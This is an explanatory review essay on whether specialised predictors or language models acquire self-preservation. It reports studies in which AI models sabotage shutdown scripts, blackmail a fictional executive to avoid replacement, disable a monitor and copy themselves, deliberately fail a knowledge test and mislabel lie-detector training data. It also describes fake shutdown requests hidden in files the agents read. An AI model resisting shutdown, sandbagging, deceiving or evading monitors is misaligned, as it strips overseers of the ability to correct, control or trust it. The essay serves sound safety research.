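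So a narrow change can spread even when no human writing is involved, but here only a preference for a different answer spread. Suppose engineers retrain a weather network to overstate the chance of rain in Norway. It might start to overstate the chance in Sweden too, but that would be a fault rather than a goal. The network couldn't start recommending hitmen, because it has never learned what they are and has no way to mention them. The fine-tuning experiments therefore don't show that a protein or weather network would acquire goals or care about being switched off.

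This protection comes from what the network has learned and what it can output. It would be weaker for a weather system built on a language model, even if users asked it only about the weather.

### When a narrow skill needs broad training

A network trained from scratch doesn't carry over a general model's earlier training, but this approach may not always work. Michaud and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which a network receives a row of 64 ones and zeros. For each of four simple tasks, it must decide whether four particular positions contain an odd or even number of ones. For a fifth task, it must decide this for all 16 positions together.

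The combined task is very hard to learn directly because changing any one of the 16 digits reverses the answer. A network that has identified 15 of the right positions still does no better than guessing, so it gets almost no sign that it is making progress. The four simple tasks make the combined task easier to learn, because a network that can answer all of them only has to combine their results.

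Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks, and 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples. When they trained another 40 on the combined task alone, none did. Both groups had to learn the combined task, so the difference came from the broader training.

This gives some support to the argument that strong abilities require general training, but only for skills that build on simpler ones. The researchers stress that the puzzle is artificial and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a vast collection of text. Where a task does require simpler skills first, a developer might train the system on just those skills. That training would be broader than the task but still much narrower than training on everything people write.

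### Cutting a module out of a general model

If broad training is necessary, developers could train a general model and then keep only the part they need. Michaud and colleagues found that skills often share neurons, the small units that make up a network, which makes this harder. They trained networks on two separate groups of tasks, then used pruning, which deletes the parts of a network that matter least to a chosen skill. They deleted as much as they could without losing the skill they wanted, but a little retraining often brought back some of the skill they were trying to remove.

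The amount of overlap depended on the network's random starting weights. The researchers reduced the overlap by training the network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons' weights towards zero. In the small puzzle networks, this let them delete more neurons and permanently remove the unwanted skill.

They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to make a smaller model that predicts Python code. Deleting neurons made the model's predictions much worse at first, but further training on Python restored most of the lost performance. For a given size and amount of training data, this worked better than training a small model from scratch. After enough retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the least useful ones, so pruning hadn't isolated a separate set of "Python neurons".

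Michaud and colleagues showed that pruning a language model can produce a smaller one that is good at Python, but they didn't test whether it had lost its other abilities. Developers may also favour this method because pruning a model they already have takes less data than training a new one.

Another option is distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to match the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pruning usually worked better in these experiments. Distillation can also pass on more than the chosen task, even though the student starts as a separate network and sees only examples from that task. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but training another model on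 the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

Askin and colleagues found that a student model can pick up misalignment from its teacher even when the student writes all its own training answers and the teacher only scores how likely each word is. The training material affected how much misalignment the student picked up, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks were most affected. The students started as copies of the model the teachers came from, so the result doesn't show that a small network with random starting weights would inherit the same behaviour.

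The original claim is therefore much weaker for modules made from general models. Such a module may do only one job and learn it entirely by reducing error, but it can still keep characters and abilities it learned in earlier training. Testing it only on that job would miss the problem Betley and colleagues found. Their model wrote insecure code, as it was trained to, but it also gave harmful answers when people asked about unrelated subjects such as their marriages.

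## What has produced self-preserving behaviour where it has been seen

Nearly all the experiments on self-preservation involve language models. Learning to predict human text, reinforcement learning, the assigned task and the wording of the test could all cause the behaviour in these models. The most useful studies change one of these factors and check whether the behaviour changes too.

### What models learn to say about shutdown

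The first large tests recorded only what models said they preferred. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write test questions for other language models. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), they found that larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals. Models also expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people like.

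This trend suggests that reinforcement learning strengthens the stated preference, but it doesn't show where the preference comes from. Learning to predict text may already have taught the model to write as a character who wants to survive, and human raters may then have liked answers in that voice.

*Alignment Pretraining* separates these possibilities better because it includes tests of models that had only learned to predict text. The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, that would be useful for many goals.

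On the main set of questions, the version trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs to the ordinary text lowered it to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%.

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the 45% figure does not indicate a strong preference for survival. The differences between versions are more informative. They show that, even without training on rewards, the text a predictor is given can affect whether it chooses the self-preserving answer. But the scores also cover other subjects, including deception and flattery, and choosing an answer is much easier than acting on it.

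Error reduction can also teach a model self-preservation directly, if the training answers express it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In 36 new scenarios, these models tended to argue against shutdown, for instance because it would lose unfinished work. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although the model neither refused to shut down nor deceived anyone.

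### A shutdown script in the middle of a task

In a study first released in 2025 and published in 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models with access to tools a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

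*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of the first 100 runs. When o3 was instructed to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. The full study covered thirteen models. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

Telling models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but only 2% of the time when told that the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

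Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then built a similar test, which they describe in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025). They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if it requested the next problem straight after the warning, so trying to save its work first counted as a failure. They ran each version about 1,000 times:

| Version of the test | Compliance |
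|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions mention shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions put shutdown ahead of everything else | 100% |
| Same, but a newer model will replace this one after shutdown | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% after 1,000 runs with no failures, but a strong survival drive should have produced a much higher rate. Compliance in the last version is particularly hard to reconcile with such a drive, because a model that valued running for its own sake would lose just as much by shutting down after the task as during it.

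Rajamanoharan and Nanda attribute the resistance to ambiguous instructions. The user had asked for two incompatible things without making clear which mattered more. Some models may also have treated the shutdown as part of the puzzle. This possibility appeared in Gemini's written reasoning in 33% of the failures in the original version and 89% of those after an advance warning.

One reader replied that the results fit the instrumental argument equally well. On this view, the model recognises that shutdown would stop it from finishing the task but gives more weight to a clear order. Another commenter distinguished a model's "narrow" reason to stay on, which lasts only while shutdown threatens the current task, from a "general" tendency to preserve itself whenever it can. The first reader answered that the theory had always predicted the narrow reason.

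The first reader is right about the theory. The introduction's chess robot also left the plug alone once the penalty for interfering was high enough. The DeepMind results are good evidence against a built-in drive in these models, but they are compatible with an instrumental reason that clear instructions outweigh. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models resisted more when told they would never run again. This could reflect a concern for survival, but a permanent shutdown also removes any chance of finishing the task later.

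### Blackmail in a fictional company

In Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", researchers gave 16 models from several companies a business goal and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Several models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to reach their goals.

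The study also varied the reasons for misbehaving. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *SurvAIval* that either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction was enough to produce harmful actions. The goal conflict led models to leak confidential documents. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat* (2025) adds that models acted ethically when the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict. The harmful behaviour therefore didn't depend on a threat to the model's survival.

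Models may also have behaved differently because they recognised a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being evaluated. This doesn't prove that belief in the scenario caused the blackmail, because the researchers sorted runs by what the model wrote and didn't control what it believed.

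An earlier evaluation by Apollo Research suggests that the assigned goal also contributes. Chin reports that OpenAI's o1, given a strongly worded goal, tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests. When the researchers removed the strong wording, the figure fell below 1%. In about 2% of tests where o1 learned that a replacement was coming, it tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement.

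Anthropic's later investigation of the blackmail, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), considers three possible sources: rewards meant to make the model helpful and harmless, rewards for other abilities, and expectations about AI that the model had learned from human text. The paper attributes the blackmail mainly to the third. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when a model was working alone with tools and had a chance to do harm, it fell back on how AIs behave in stories.

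Several results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, training on about 10,000 examples of the model resisting similar temptations lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples that also explained the model's ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%.

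These findings suggest that the character a model adopts strongly affects what it does. They are weaker evidence about the original cause, because an intervention can stop a behaviour without revealing what started it. Kutasov and colleagues also argue that rewards weren't the cause, because behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. But that experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so it couldn't show what happens when training rewards a model for getting past obstacles in difficult coding problems.

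Claude Opus 4.5 later scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests. Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), describes four other failures in leading models, including code sabotage and help with fraud. Agents still behaved harmfully, but much of that behaviour had little to do with survival.

### The same models in two newer tests

Two studies from late 2026 give very different impressions of current agents. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of ordinary programming work and asked seven models to continue from there. Each model could verify the request by checking a digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time in the three sets of tasks.

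Zhang and colleagues instead built 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to report its own fault when the report will lead to its deletion. They counted arguing, stalling, misreporting and direct interference as self-preservation. Fifteen models did at least one of these in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. In 70% of those cases, the step the person needed never happened.

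Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of self-preserving behaviour in the *SurvAIval* scenarios, at 64%. The same model failed to comply at most 1.1% of the time in any of the *ShutdownMod* tests with signatures. Its training was the same, so the difference must come from the situations and from what each study counted. The *SurvAIval* scenarios usually combine a threat of permanent deletion with little oversight, and the agent has to carry out the unwelcome step itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can look self-preserving if it forgets the step or ends the conversation too early.

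The signature check also made a large difference. Without one, failures to comply with shutdown requests rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from zero to 23% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in one collection of tasks. Some of this was probably sensible caution, since a stranger could easily switch off an agent that obeyed every shutdown message. When the researchers hid false shutdown requests in files that the models read, Fable 5 stopped for only one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26.

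But doubts about authority don't explain every failure. In recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Models often said that the task came first or was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 received a budget warning with an instruction to stop, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Others agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing shutdown, which looks more like a mistake about the procedure than resistance.

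The *SurvAIval* study separates concern for the task from concern for the agent more clearly. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, the share of runs in which agents resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. When the scenario instead guaranteed that the work would continue without the agent, the share citing the task fell by about half and the share citing their own fate didn't change.

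Stated reasons can be misleading, so the researchers also compared pairs of scenarios that differed in who would bear the cost:

- Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score changed nothing.
- Agents helping to train a lie detector mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of runs when it would monitor them, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human.
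- Agents resisted deleting their own memory in 54% of runs when it held a clinic's only copy of some notes, and in 10% when it didn't.
- Agents protected an ordinary software tool from a cost cut in 64% of runs, and protected themselves in 51%, although this difference could be due to chance.

The knowledge test is the strongest evidence here that some agents protect themselves and not only their work. The clinic and the cost cut show that apparent self-protection can be unrelated to the agent's survival. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related bias in models' judgements. Models considered the same upgrade both as the software in use and as its possible replacement. As the software in use, they tended to favour keeping themselves when the replacement was only slightly better, but this tendency weakened as the replacement's advantage grew.

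All these situations are artificial. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence supports it but has serious limitations, not that it is unlikely. None of the studies gave strong grounds for predicting behaviour in real use. The reviewers also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results.

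### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for these results, and each predicts that a different change would affect the behaviour:

| Explanation | Observation that would tell it from the others |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human or fictional characters | Resistance changes with the stories in the training text, while the task and instructions stay the same |
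| Survival as a means to the task | Resistance stops when the task is over or somebody else is certain to finish it |
| Habits rewarded in training | Resistance grows with reward for getting past obstacles, and continues when it no longer helps the task |
| Confusion about instructions | Resistance stops when a clear and genuine order puts shutdown first |

Confusion about which instructions took priority explains much of the behaviour in Palisade's test, since making the priorities clear removed most of the resistance. It can't explain why agents failed a knowledge test on purpose, because that test's instructions were no harder to interpret when deletion was at stake.

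The task explanation fits DeepMind's finding that models complied once they had finished the task. It also fits the drop in resistance in *SurvAIval* when the work could continue without the agent. But resistance didn't drop among agents that cited their own fate, so it may have had a different cause in those agents.

Models may be imitating the many stories about machines fighting for their lives, since the situation resembles them and most models can probably recognise the resemblance. In almost every run of the *SurvAIval* scenarios, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, yet they still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of those runs, respectively. This would be odd if they were hiding a real wish to survive from their testers, but might be expected if they were playing a part.

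Test designers can also suggest a self-preserving role to a model by listing harmful options. When *Survive at All Costs* (2026) removed these options from its prompts, models under threat still produced risky behaviour at a similar rate, so the threat itself was enough of a cue.

The explanation from rewarded habits has the least direct evidence. Chin reports Palisade's suggestion that training on maths and coding rewards models for getting round obstacles, and that they may treat a shutdown script as another obstacle. Perez and colleagues' trend and the resistance to shutdown in *School of Reward Hacks* both fit this explanation loosely. A better test would reward two copies of one predictor for solving the same coding problems, but give only one copy obstacles that it could get round. If only that copy later resisted shutdown, even after finishing its task, the habit would be the likely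 cause.

More than one explanation can be true of the same run. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model assigned to serve American interests reasons that decommissioning would end its ability to do so, and decides to use the executive's affair. This closely follows the instrumental argument, but the model had also been trained on many stories in which an AI reasons this way, so its reasoning could be a plan, an imitation of one, or both. To prevent the behaviour, engineers could change the stories if it is imitation, but would have to change the goal if it is a plan.

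### What this says about specialised predictors

None of these studies tested a network that only forecasts weather, predicts protein shapes or evaluates chess positions. The review by Uuk and colleagues covers only general-purpose AI, so it doesn't show whether specialised predictors behave the same way. The closest evidence from a narrow system comes from the surprise-avoiding *Tetris* and *Doom* agents, but they were trained to act through reinforcement learning, so they weren't pure predictors.

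Most of the tests wouldn't make sense for a weather network. It can't read an email about its replacement, and it has no command for disabling a script. Zhang and colleagues point out that a language model without tools can at most ask people not to turn it off. A weather network can't do even that, because it outputs only quantities such as temperature and wind speed. All four explanations also require something it lacks. It wasn't trained on stories, receives no instructions it could misunderstand, and wasn't rewarded for getting past obstacles. Its task gives it a reason to survive only if it represents the task as continuing after the current forecast.

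A forecaster's output could still affect whether it stays in use. Suppose an electricity company plans to replace its demand forecaster unless the forecasts help to justify a new contract. Predicting higher demand would then make the forecaster more likely to be kept. Engineers could test for this behaviour by running the network on identical weather and demand records, with and without information about the contract. As with the imagined shutdown warning for a chess network, training to reduce error would not favour using this information unless it also helped to predict demand.

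Selection could also favour errors that keep a forecaster in use, much as the outer loop favoured influence in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. If the company tries twenty forecasters and keeps the one managers like best, it may keep one whose errors happen to please them. Engineers who tested the network for a reaction to the threat of replacement would find nothing, so they would also have to examine how the company chooses between forecasters.

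The lack of reports of specialised predictors protecting themselves is strong evidence only if someone would probably have noticed such behaviour. For example, an engineer might think there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of predictor skews its forecasts to stay in use. Finding no sign of this lowers the estimate to about 9.5% if ordinary operation would reveal it only 5% of the time, but to about 1.1% if a controlled test would reveal it 90% of the time. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against open resistance, such as interfering with a shutdown, because operators routinely replace and switch off forecasting software and would notice interference. But most of that software had no means of resisting, which is a better reason for confidence than the lack of reports.
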